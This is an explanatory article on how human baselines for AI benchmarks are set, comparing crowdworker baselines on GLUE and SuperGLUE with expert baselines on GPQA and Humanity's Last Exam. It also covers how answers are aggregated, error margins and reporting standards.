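# Who counts as the human baseline in AI benchmarks: crowdworkers or experts

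## What a human baseline is and how it is measured

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a benchmark, used as a comparison for AI systems that take the same test. When a company or a newspaper reports that an AI system has "surpassed human performance", it usually means that the system scored above this baseline. "Human performance" may refer to the score of two thousand paid online workers, fifteen specialists or a single student.

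A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Storks, Gao and Chai (2019), in *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference*, describe benchmarks as a replacement for the Turing test, Alan Turing's 1950 proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. One complaint about that test was that it gives no graded score. Benchmarks do, so researchers can track small improvements and compare systems without testing them against each other directly.

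Most benchmarks mark each response against a reference answer, which is written by people and can be wrong. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes a reading question about what changes the motion of a moving object, where "mass of the object" counts as true and "the object's mass" counts as false. A reader who treats the two alike loses a mark either way, so a perfect score may be out of reach however able the reader is. A human baseline therefore partly measures agreement with whoever wrote the reference answers. In the first version of SQuAD, a well-known reading test, it measures almost nothing else, because the researchers collected at least three workers' answers to each question, took one as the "human" answer and marked it against the others.

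### The choices that fix a baseline

The main choice is whom to test. Many benchmark builders hire crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks through an online platform and usually have no special training in them. Others recruit domain experts, who have advanced training in the question's field. Some also test skilled non-experts, who are highly educated but answer questions outside their own field. GPQA, a science benchmark, tested both experts and skilled non-experts.

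The human baseline on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions, varies widely with who is tested. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) gave six university students 20 problems drawn at random from the 5,000 in the test set. The students had one hour and had to calculate by hand. A computer science PhD student who does not especially like mathematics solved 8 problems, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18, or 90%, and missed the other two through small arithmetic errors. The remaining four students solved 13, 14, 15 and 18. The six average about 72%, and Hendrycks and colleagues add that an expert with enough time should in theory reach 100%. An AI system that scores 75% on MATH is therefore far above the human baseline if that baseline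 is the PhD student, slightly above it if it is the average of the six, and well below it if it is the gold medallist.

Hendrycks and colleagues offered their human scores on MATH as a rough comparison, but later users have relied on them more heavily. When the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled a table of human baselines in 2026, it entered the PhD student's 40% as the score of "skilled generalists" and the medallist's 90% as that of "top performers". Both categories also draw on other benchmarks, but each of these MATH scores comes from one person working for an hour.

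*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes testing a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting the percentage of them whom an AI system outscores. This sample suits a comparison between AI and human thinking in general, but it would suit a graduate chemistry test badly, since most of the sample would be guessing. A middle course is to test several groups and score them separately, as *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities in language models, did with twelve high-school students, twelve PhD students and twelve IT engineers.

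Even the term "expert" is imprecise. A biologist, whatever their degree, is a skilled non-expert when answering a physics question. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, matched each person to questions in their own subfield. It also recruited these people separately from the experts who built the benchmark, which matters because someone who helped write a test may remember the answers.

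Then come preparation, pay, time and tools, and here recent practice runs from a few minutes to a few working days:

- For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), 424 online workers earned £15 an hour and spent about 53 minutes on 18 questions each, or three minutes a question. They could use the internet and AI tools, provided they did not rely on AI alone.
- The *AwarenessBench* participants had up to about five hours and received $70 if their work passed quality checks. They could use pen and paper, a calculator and a dictionary, but no search engine or chatbot.
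- *TasteVal* (2026) is a test of judgement in designing AI experiments. Its 24 experts each got 4 to 16 hours of paid reading before they even started. They then worked under the same time and computing limits as the AI systems, with the same AI model to write their code, and had to design and interpret the experiments unaided.

The tools that participants are allowed to use can change what a human baseline measures. If they may consult a chatbot, their score partly reflects the chatbot's performance. But banning all aids can mean comparing a person working from memory with an AI system that has a search engine. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same instructions, response format and tools.

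Readers can judge these choices only if they are reported. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out a reporting standard for AI developers who test whether their models could help people misuse chemistry or biology. They wrote it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and they grade each item at two levels.

| Subject | Minimum disclosure | Also needed for full credit |
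|---|---|---|
| The people | How many took part; their qualifications and, for experts, their field and their education or experience | How the evaluators recruited them, and any bias this is likely to bring |
| Their scores | A suitable summary, such as the mean | The uncertainty, the reason for choosing that summary, and any important difference between the human test and the AI test |
| The conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the evaluators motivated people, and how long a typical question actually took |
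| If there is no human baseline | A reason, and some other way to interpret the AI's score | Supporting detail for the reason, and a defence of the substitute with its main uncertainties |

The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could meet it by honestly describing a weak baseline. It is still demanding. Even the MATH paper, which is more open about its participants than many, reports their number, backgrounds, time limit and tools, but gives no uncertainty estimate and nothing about recruitment or incentives. McCaslin and colleagues also point out that when evaluators give people too little time or reason to try, the baseline comes out too low and the AI looks more dangerous than it is. In an advertisement, the same error makes the AI look more impressive than it is.

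### Combining several people's answers

When several people answer each question, researchers have to combine the answers into one score. They often use a majority vote, which takes the most common answer to each question. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) used a vote of five crowdworkers for the language benchmark GLUE.

A vote can score much higher than the people in it. Suppose that each question has two possible answers, that five annotators are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The majority is right when three, four or all five of them are right:

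10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

If five people each answer 80% of questions correctly and their errors are independent, their majority vote is correct 94.2% of the time. Averaging their scores gives 80%, and counting a question as solved if at least one of them gets it right gives 99.97%. *TasteVal* uses a rule similar to the at-least-one rule, with the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. All three rules are valid, but they measure different things. The average describes a typical annotator, the vote describes a panel, and the at-least-one rule describes the best that anyone in the group managed.

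The gain from voting depends on two assumptions. First, annotators must be right more than half the time, because below that, voting lowers accuracy. Five independent annotators who are each right 40% of the time get only 32% of answers right by majority vote. Second, their errors must be independent, an assumption real people are more likely to break. If five annotators all answer the same 80 out of 100 questions correctly and make the same mistakes on the other 20, each scores 80%, and their majority vote also scores 80%.

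A 2026 study of online marketing professionals shows how strong such overlap can be. In an A/B test, a company shows some visitors one version of a web page and the rest another, and records which does better, for instance in sales. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) asked 15 practitioners with at least two years' experience running such tests to pick the winners of 50 real tests from screenshots. Each side won 25 of the tests, and all the results were statistically significant. Dooskin excluded anyone who had studied the published library that the tests came from, and dropped answers where a practitioner recognised the test.

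The practitioners were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. Yet they often agreed with one another. Pairs of practitioners averaged 0.53 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa with the real outcomes was about zero.

A standard formula gives the effective number of independent people in a group whose votes are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between different people's votes on the same question, *n* people provide as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent people. Dooskin estimated ρ at 0.54, so 15 experts provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones.

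The evidence that the experts shared their errors is that they mostly backed the same page, apparently because they had learned the same lore about what makes a page sell. The failed vote does not prove this by itself, since 15 independent coin-flippers would also have got about half the questions right. But coin-flippers would have split on which page to back. With 50 questions, the study also cannot rule out a little real skill, because the upper end of its range for kappa corresponds to roughly 58% correct. It comes from Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of this kind and gains if human experts look poor, a conflict of interest that the paper declares. The agreement between the experts is the more reliable finding, and the one that matters for baselines. A five-person vote on a benchmark may represent five opinions or not many more than one, and readers can tell which only from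 the individual answers.

### How precise the score is

A baseline also depends on which questions people were given. Researchers rarely pay people to take a whole benchmark, so they draw a sample of questions, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual estimate of the standard error as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *s* is the score and *n* is the number of independent questions. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A score of 90% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, so the margin is about 6 points either way, from 84% to 96%.

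This is enough to account for many reported AI leads over humans. Suppose an AI system scores 93% on 100 questions and the human baseline, measured on a different 100 questions, is 90%. The margin of error on the difference is nearly 8 points, so the three-point lead could easily be due to chance. The comparison is usually more precise if both answer the same questions, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. But researchers can only use that overlap if they have the human results for each question, not just a single published percentage.

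The simple margin is a little too narrow for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with a known true score and found that, at 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives about 83% to 94% in the example above. The simple margin is even more too narrow when questions come in groups, such as several about one passage. Miller found that allowing for the groups tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark.

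With 20 questions, as in the MATH comparison, the simple formula fails, giving the medallist's score of 90% an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval runs from about 70% to 97% for the medallist and from about 22% to 61% for the PhD student. These intervals don't overlap, so the gap between the two is real, but the gap between the medallist and the student who solved 15 problems may be due to chance.

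All these margins account for the sampling of questions but not of people, and adding questions cannot make up for testing too few people. If the PhD student had attempted all 5,000 test problems, the score would have measured that one person very precisely but would still have been weak evidence about PhD students in general.

### What people use a baseline for

How much of this matters depends on what the baseline is used for. Nangia and Bowman measured human performance on GLUE to learn how much room for improvement the benchmark still had. Their crowdworkers averaged 87.1 when the best system scored 83.9, which left a little room. A low estimate of human ability is cautious for this purpose, because better-trained workers would presumably do at least as well as hastily trained ones, making the true room for improvement at least as large as the measured gap. Nangia and Bowman accordingly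 called their estimate conservative.

A human baseline can also show that a benchmark's questions are answerable. On WNLI, a GLUE task that requires working out what a pronoun refers to, no AI system on the leaderboard had done better than always giving the most common answer. Several papers had suggested that the task was broken, but crowdworkers scored 95.9% on it, which ruled out that explanation. This kind of check doesn't need a representative sample, because one capable person is enough. The medallist who was tested on MATH made only arithmetic slips, which is good evidence that its questions can be answered.

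Headlines use human baselines to claim that AI has passed people, often with the word "superhuman". In this field, the word means only that a system scored above the human baseline, regardless of which people set it. Any shortcut that lowers the human score, such as thin instructions, poor pay or a one-hour limit, makes the claim easier to reach. A low baseline is therefore conservative as a measure of how much AI can still improve, but it favors AI in a comparison with people. The researchers who collected the baseline may have intended only the first use, but the number stays on the leaderboard after systems pass it, and other people then read it as the point where AI overtakes humans.

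## GLUE and SuperGLUE: crowdworkers as the human baseline

GLUE, released in 2018, combines nine English-language tasks. In each, a system reads one or two sentences and judges, for example, whether a film review is favourable or whether one sentence implies another. The GLUE score is the plain average of the nine task scores. Different teams had measured human performance on some of the tasks in different ways, so in 2019 Nangia and Bowman tested people on all nine with one method.

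### Testing crowdworkers on GLUE

Nangia and Bowman recruited workers through Hybrid, a platform similar to Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For each task, a worker read brief instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, five to a page, with a button that revealed the correct answers. Anyone who got at least 65% right could continue. This pass mark screened out few people because workers could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. The researchers meant it only to encourage a reasonable effort.

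The main test used 500 random items from each task's test set, or 145 for WNLI, the small pronoun task. Five workers labelled each item, and the majority vote became the human answer. The task that asks how similar two sentences are used the average rating instead. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the main test.

The workers scored 87.1. BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, scored 80.5, and the best system of May 2019, a BERT variant called BigBird, scored 83.9. The workers were clearly ahead on six tasks and behind on three.

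Nangia and Bowman's best evidence that their estimate is conservative comes from CoLA, which tests whether people can tell if a sentence is grammatical. It is scored by correlation with the reference answers, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect agreement. By majority vote, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students, whom CoLA's creators had tested on 200 sentences, scored 71.3. The two groups saw different samples and probably different instructions (the crowdworkers had to judge whether a native speaker had produced the sentence), so training in linguistics may not explain the whole gap.

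The choice between crowdworkers and students matters less for the overall score than for CoLA, which is one of nine tasks. Using the students' CoLA result instead of the workers' raises the human average by only half a point, to 87.6. On CoLA itself, the choice mattered more in 2019, when BigBird's 65.4 was one point behind the workers and six behind the students. Two years later, the top system trailed neither group. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) lists its CoLA score on the leaderboard as 71.5, level with the students.

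### Why the workers lost on Quora questions

The workers fell furthest behind BERT on a task that involved judging whether two questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, mean the same thing. The workers got 80.4% right and BERT got 89.3%. The gap was wider on F1, which penalises both missed duplicates and false alarms, with the workers scoring 59.5 and BERT 72.1.

BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled question pairs, while the workers had seen 20. The difference matters because the labels follow no rule that is easy to state. "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" are labelled as the same question. Two questions about how long a power bank takes to charge are labelled as different, apparently because one has a capacity of 10,000 mAh and the other 13,000. Nangia and Bowman did not have the material the dataset's creators had used,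 and could not write concise instructions that matched the labels. A system with hundreds of thousands of examples can learn such patterns without instructions.

Two further experiments support this explanation. In one, Nangia and Bowman retrained BERT on less data. Its accuracy on the Quora task fell to 77.8% with 1,000 training pairs, below the workers' accuracy, and to 75.4% with 500. Across all nine tasks, BERT averaged 68.5 when trained on at most 500 examples per task. The workers had a lifetime of experience with English, but 500 examples is still 25 times as many as they were given.

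The other experiment kept only the items on which all five workers agreed, which should remove many cases where the instructions were unclear.

| | All sampled items: workers | All items: BERT | Unanimous items: workers | Unanimous items: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE average | 87.1 | 80.5 | 93.7 | 83.5 |
| Quora pairs, accuracy | 80.4 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
| Quora pairs, F1 | 59.5 | 72.1 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
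| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 83.6 | 69.2 |

On items where all five workers independently agreed, their overall lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2, and Quora was the only task on which they were still behind. Some of that gain is an artefact, because dropping the items people disagree on also drops items they find hard. But on Quora, the reference answer still contradicted the workers' unanimous answer on about one pair in ten. On those pairs, the workers probably had a different idea of "the same question" from whoever wrote the labels, and BERT had learned the labellers' idea.

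### A record that lasted weeks

*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reported that by early July 2019 a system called XLNet had scored 88.4 on GLUE, 1.3 points above the crowdworkers. XLNet beat them on four of the nine tasks.

Much of the rise came from WNLI, a small task with 147 test items. In May the best systems still scored 65.1 on it. By July researchers had found a way to generate extra training data for it, and the best score was 90.4, still more than five points below people. Because WNLI is one of nine tasks, that gain added 2.8 points to the average. Without it, the July record would have been about 85.6, below the workers' score, so the claim that AI had passed people on GLUE depended on this one task.

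GLUE also has a diagnostic set, which experts wrote to test particular features of language. Its results don't count towards the average. The best systems scored 0.42 on this set, using a correlation measure, while human experts scored 0.80.

### How SuperGLUE set its baseline

Wang and colleagues responded to GLUE's saturation with a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE. They asked other researchers to propose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve, and received about 30 proposals. They tested BERT and a group of crowdworkers on the candidates, dropped those where BERT won or came close, and chose eight tasks. On one dataset of near-identical sentence pairs, for example, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. People initially scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE and the best BERT-based system scored 71.5, partly because the tasks had been selected this way. The gap showed that in 2019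 there were tasks on which people clearly outperformed BERT, but not that people were 18 points better at understanding language in general.

Wang and colleagues collected the human scores for four of the eight tasks. According to the appendix to *SuperGLUE*, workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who did at least as well as the median worker could continue, a much stricter filter than GLUE's 65%. Five workers then voted on each of 100 test items, or on the full test set for the pronoun task WSC. They earned an average of $23.75 an hour. The other four human scores came from older papers, including Nangia and Bowman's figure for RTE, a task that GLUE and SuperGLUE share.

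Systems passed the human baseline of 89.8 in about 19 months. Google's T5 scored 88.9 in 2019 (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, 2019). Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models had reached 90.3 by 6 January 2021 (He, Liu and colleagues, *DeBERTa*, 2020). The table compares that 90.3 with the human baseline. Where a task has two measures, the table gives their average.

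| Task | Origin of the human score | Items people answered | People | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | New | 100 of 3,245 | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB: does the text commit its author to a claim? | New | 100 of 250 | 97.4 | 96.7 |
| COPA: choose the likelier cause or effect | New | 100 of 500 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC: mark each possible answer true or false | Older paper | All 166 | 66.9 | 76.0 |
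| ReCoRD: fill in a name missing from a news item | Older paper | All 10,000 | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE: does one text imply another? | Older paper | 500 of 3,000 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC: does a word have the same sense twice? | Older paper | About 300 of 1,400 | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC: what does the pronoun refer to? | New | All 146 | 100.0 | 95.9 |

People scored higher than DeBERTa on five of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. DeBERTa had the higher average because of its nine-point lead on MultiRC. Without that task, people would have led 93.1 to 92.3.

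The MultiRC baseline is also one of the least certain. SuperGLUE lists a human F1 of 81.8, but Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), who introduced the task in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, reported 88.1 on a subset of their data. Using 88.1 instead raises the human average to 90.2, almost level with DeBERTa. A two-point rise in the task's other measure, the share of questions with every answer marked correctly, would then put people ahead. The subsets may differ in difficulty, so 88.1 is not necessarily the better number. Raffel and colleagues, whose T5 model beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD, suspected that the scoring of both tasks favoured machine-made answers.

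Shavrina and Malykh argue that people never lost first place on SuperGLUE. They replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and get 88.7 for people and 87.6 for DeBERTa. But people lead because of two diagnostic sets that Shavrina and Malykh add and the official score leaves out, not because of the geometric mean. People do much better than DeBERTa on both sets. With them included, people also lead on the ordinary average, by 89.4 to 88.3. On the eight official tasks alone, DeBERTa leads even on the geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

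Microsoft announced that DeBERTa "surpasses human performance" on SuperGLUE, but wrote in the same post that the model was "by no means" at a human level of language understanding. Samuel Bowman, who had worked on the human baselines for both GLUE and SuperGLUE, told VentureBeat that there was no reason to expect SuperGLUE to detect much further progress (*AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, 2021).

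### Was the comparison fair?

Declerck and colleagues argue that it was not, and that claims of superhuman language understanding are unjustified. Some of their objections could change the result much more than others.

They emphasize most that people and systems answered different items. On BoolQ, people answered 3% of the test set. Because random sampling favours neither side, this makes the human score imprecise but not too low. The small samples on BoolQ and WiC alone give the human average a margin of error of roughly one point either way, about twice DeBERTa's lead. DeBERTa had matched the human baseline, but the data could not show that it had surpassed it.

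Low pay is a weaker objection. Declerck and colleagues suggest that $3.60 an hour may have depressed the human score on ReCoRD. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) report that rate for the 2,257 workers who checked the dataset's automatically generated questions. Yet people scored 91.5 on ReCoRD and 89.0 on BoolQ, where they earned $23.75 an hour. Since the tasks differ in difficulty, this doesn't show that pay is irrelevant, but Declerck and colleagues cite no experiment that varied pay on the same task. Even if better pay had raised the human ReCoRD score to DeBERTa's, the human average on SuperGLUE would have risen by about 0.35 points, less than DeBERTa's overall lead.

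They also attribute what they call an 18.2% human error rate on MultiRC to undisclosed pay. That figure is 100 minus the F1 score, not an error rate.

Inconsistent scoring could have affected the comparison more. Most SuperGLUE baselines are majority votes, but the 80% on WiC is an average of four individual scores of 79, 79, 80 and 82, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados reported in *WiC* (2018). A majority vote would probably have scored higher, and four extra points on WiC would have cancelled DeBERTa's overall lead, but it is unclear whether a vote would have gained that much. Two of the annotators labelled the same 50 items and agreed on 80% of them, whereas they would have agreed on about 68% if their errors had been independent. They seem to have made some of the same mistakes, which voting can't remove.

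SQuAD, the reading test, was similarly inconsistent in how it measured human performance. Its first version scored one worker's answer against the others, and the second took a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers. Workers on the first version earned $9 an hour and were advised to answer five questions in two minutes, while those on the second earned $10.50 an hour and had a minute per question. On exact matches, the best systems led people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The second version also added unanswerable questions, so the scoring rule can't fully explain the smaller gap.

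Faulty reference answers are the most serious objection, because they can consistently favour systems over humans. In one MultiRC passage, an art collector dies at the age of 81. The reference answers accept "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" but reject "81". A careful reader loses marks on this question, while a system loses fewer if it has learned the labellers' quirks, as BERT apparently did with Quora.

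Declerck and colleagues found these examples by looking where human scores were suspiciously low, so the examples don't show how common the errors are. They also asked 25 people at a Danish conference to judge six WiC items, and the majority disagreed with the reference answer on three. WiC's reference answers were generated automatically from dictionary entries that the annotators couldn't see. *WiC = TSV = WSD* (2021) reports that looking up the sentences in WordNet, a source of those entries, matches about half of the items, and that guessing the rest gets 76.1% of the test right. SuperGLUE's rules forbid systems to use WordNet, and none of the five best systems that Declerck and colleagues list had passed the human score of 80% on WiC by 2023.

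A larger study did measure how often people reject reference answers, on other benchmarks. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) took 30 items from each of ten tests of everyday and social reasoning, on topics such as irony, moral judgement and what other people believe. They had 240 online participants, about 24 per item, rate every answer option from 1 to 100. On average, only 63.5% of participants favoured the reference answer, and on 80 of the 300 items fewer than half did. For example, most participants thought the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" was supportive, but the reference answer is "unsupportive".

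If every item had two options, even a large crowd voting on these tests could score at most about 73%. A system that scored 90% would count as superhuman, although it had only predicted the labels better than people did. These tasks are unusually subjective, however, and the figures don't apply to GLUE, where the workers' votes matched more than 90% of the reference answers on five of the nine tasks.

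Most of these corrections would raise the human score, and several are large enough to erase a half-point lead. It is less clear that they would close the gap with later systems. By 2023 the human baseline had slipped to eighth place on SuperGLUE, and the best systems beat it on six of ten tasks, counting the diagnostic sets. Declerck and colleagues concede that, without new tests under fair conditions, nobody can claim that humans are better than the systems either.

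## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam: experts as the human baseline

Experts can write a benchmark's questions or take the test, but only taking it produces a human baseline. GPQA's experts wrote questions and answered one another's. Nearly 1,000 experts helped write Humanity's Last Exam, but no group of people appears to have taken it.

### How GPQA's experts were tested

GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. An expert wrote each question, and a second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave feedback. The writer could then revise the question once before a third expert tried it. Three skilled non-experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields, also tried each question with web access. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, far more than the crowdworkers on GLUE earned, and the non-experts could earn large bonuses for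 correct answers.

The experts got 65% right and the non-experts 34%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The non-experts were clever, well paid and able to use the internet, and they spent more than half an hour per question on average. They still scored only nine percentage points above guessing, so the questions do require specialist knowledge.

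GPQA's builders also read the explanations of experts who had disagreed with the reference answer, and found that in a quarter of these cases the expert had recognised their own mistake. Adding those cases to the 65% gives the other figure often quoted for experts, 74%:

65% + (0.25 × 35%) ≈ 74%

The 74% is best read as an estimate of how many reference answers are sound. It is a poor human baseline because it gives experts credit for mistakes they recognised afterwards, and AI scores are not adjusted in this way.

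### How Diamond's selection affects its human scores

Most AI companies report results on Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. A question qualified if both experts answered it correctly, or if one did and the other made a mistake that was clear afterwards. It also had to be one that no more than one of the three non-experts got right, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page from another testing company. This was a sensible way to find what the builders wanted, which was hard questions with clear answers, but it also means that the experts' and non-experts' own answers helped to decide which questions they were scored on.

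The usual expert score on Diamond is 81.2%. That score could not have been lower than 50%, because at least one of the two experts had to be right on every question. An 18.8% error rate means that one of the two was wrong on about 38% of the questions. Under the selection rule, all of those mistakes were recognisable. Discounting them, as the builders did to get 74%, would therefore give a score of 100% whatever the experts' ability.

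The non-experts scored 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% normally expected from guessing, but Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. That rule caps their score at 33.3% and lowers the score expected from guessing. On a four-option question, the chance that three guessers all miss is 0.75³ = 27/64, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3 × 0.25 × 0.75² = 27/64. Since these two outcomes are equally likely, guessers would average half a correct answer out of three on the questions that qualify, or 16.7%, which is less than the non-experts scored. People with a 34% chance on every question would fall to about 20% under the same rule, so selection alone can account for the non-experts' drop from 34% to 21.9%.

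### The second group of experts

In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. They scored 69.7%, according to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's table of baselines. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page credits that number to the original GPQA paper. This looks like a mix-up, since a news report quoted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* attributes a score of just under 70% to OpenAI's recruits.

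A fall from 81.2% to 69.7% should be expected with a new group, because the original experts' lucky guesses helped to get questions into Diamond and the new experts had no such advantage. In principle, 69.7% is therefore the better estimate of how experts do on these questions, but it is hard to assess because OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), leaves out the number of experts, their score, and the time and tools they had. The announcement would not meet even the minimum level of the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues.

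OpenAI announced that o1 was the first model to surpass these experts. With one attempt per question, o1 scored 77.3%, above these experts' 69.7% but below the 81.2% in the other expert baseline. Whether AI had passed experts on Diamond in September 2024 therefore depended on which experts were used for comparison. o1's scores also ranged from 92.8% in physics to 64.7% in chemistry, and without the experts' scores by subject, nobody can tell whether chemists were still ahead. OpenAI wrote that the results showed only that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

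The best models now score so high that the choice of expert group no longer matters for them. Vals AI lists a top score of 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions, and Artificial Analysis reports 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra. (Artificial Analysis's page wrongly presents the experts' 65% as their score on Diamond. That figure comes from the whole pool of questions before filtering.) Both companies have stopped using the test for new comparisons because it is saturated. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from its main index on 4 September.

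How the AI is tested can still determine whether a weaker model scores above or below the experts. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% in the UK AI Security Institute's run, below both expert groups, and 86.6% in Vals AI's run, above both. The most likely reason is that the model did much less reasoning in the Institute's run.

Scores this high also suggest that few of the reference answers are wrong. If many were, a model that knew the science would not reach 96% unless it had learned to predict the question writers' mistakes or had seen the answers in training. Both are possible with a public test, so the last few points are weak evidence of better scientific knowledge. Even without those points, the best models beat these experts on these questions, since they lead by about 15 points even over the group whose answers helped select the questions.

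### An exam that experts wrote but did not sit

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 2,500 questions meant to be the last broad academic exam of its kind for AI. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail muscle supports, and another asks for a translation of an inscription on a Roman tombstone. About three-quarters of the questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with at least five options.

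The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI organised the exam. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), a version of their paper later published in *Nature*, describes how they chose the questions. Contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, competed for $500,000 in prizes and could become co-authors. They first had to test each question on several leading AI models, and it went forward only if the models failed or, on multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed.

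Reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields then scored the questions against a rubric and suggested improvements. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. This is expert work, but it doesn't measure how well experts answer the questions. The paper's results cover only AI models.

The models available at launch scored between 2.7% and 8.5%. Phan and colleagues took such results as evidence of a significant gap between AI and "the expert human frontier", but they also acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design, which undermines that inference. A group of professors would also score close to zero on 2,500 questions chosen because those professors had failed them. The launch scores show that the filter worked, but without a human score to compare them with, they can't show how far the models were behind people.

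Filtering out questions that AI models answer correctly also tends to concentrate errors in the reference answers. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had wrong reference answers and that models almost never matched them. About 2,100 faulty questions would have passed, making up 16% of the 13,000 sent to reviewers. The 3% is only an illustration, and the reviewers may have caught most such errors. After release, the organisers also invited the public to report problems. But reviewing questions against a rubric doesn't produce an error rate, which GPQA could estimate from how often another expert disagreed with the question's writer.

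Scores have risen quickly. GPT-5 scored 25.3% in the *Nature* paper. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that collects published results, lists Claude Mythos Preview's 64.7% in April 2026 as the highest score up to June. That model could use tools, so its score is less directly comparable with earlier ones. Developers have also had access to the public questions since their release, though the organisers keep a private set to detect models fitted to them.

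### What the score means without people

Scores on Humanity's Last Exam are comparable between models that had the same tools. A rise from 25% to 65% indicates progress, but it doesn't measure how people would score on the same exam.

Nearly 1,000 specialists would together score 100% on Humanity's Last Exam if each answered only the two or three questions they had written, but no individual could come close. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, so a mathematician who solved every mathematics question and nothing else would score 41%. A model that scores 64.7% very probably outscores any person alive, but may still lose to a panel with the right specialist for each question.

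"Expert-level" could refer to either comparison. According to the *Nature* paper, high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions, but not an ability to do research independently. That seems right if "expert-level" means that the model can answer many questions that normally require an expert. High accuracy doesn't show that the model is better than the relevant expert at any of them.

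Measuring how often one expert can answer another's question would not have been prohibitively expensive. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, two 15-minute attempts at each of the 2,500 questions would cost $125,000, a quarter of the prize fund. The actual cost would be higher, because many questions would take longer and some would require finding a second specialist in a narrow field. A random sample of 200 questions would cost less and still give a usable estimate.

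### The best expert or the average one

Testing experts still leaves the choice of which expert's score to use. Two benchmarks from 2026 make opposite choices.

*TasteVal*, the test of AI experiment design, uses the best human attempt at each of its eight tasks as its human baseline. At least two people tried each task, drawn from 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The main measure is how much computing the experiments need to reach a given result. A model that matches the human result with half the computing scores 2.

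Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it beat the baseline, though the size of its lead is very uncertain. Each run cost about $280, while a human attempt cost about $9,100 on average, mostly in salary. The comparison also favors people, since it uses the best human attempt but the model's average over several runs.

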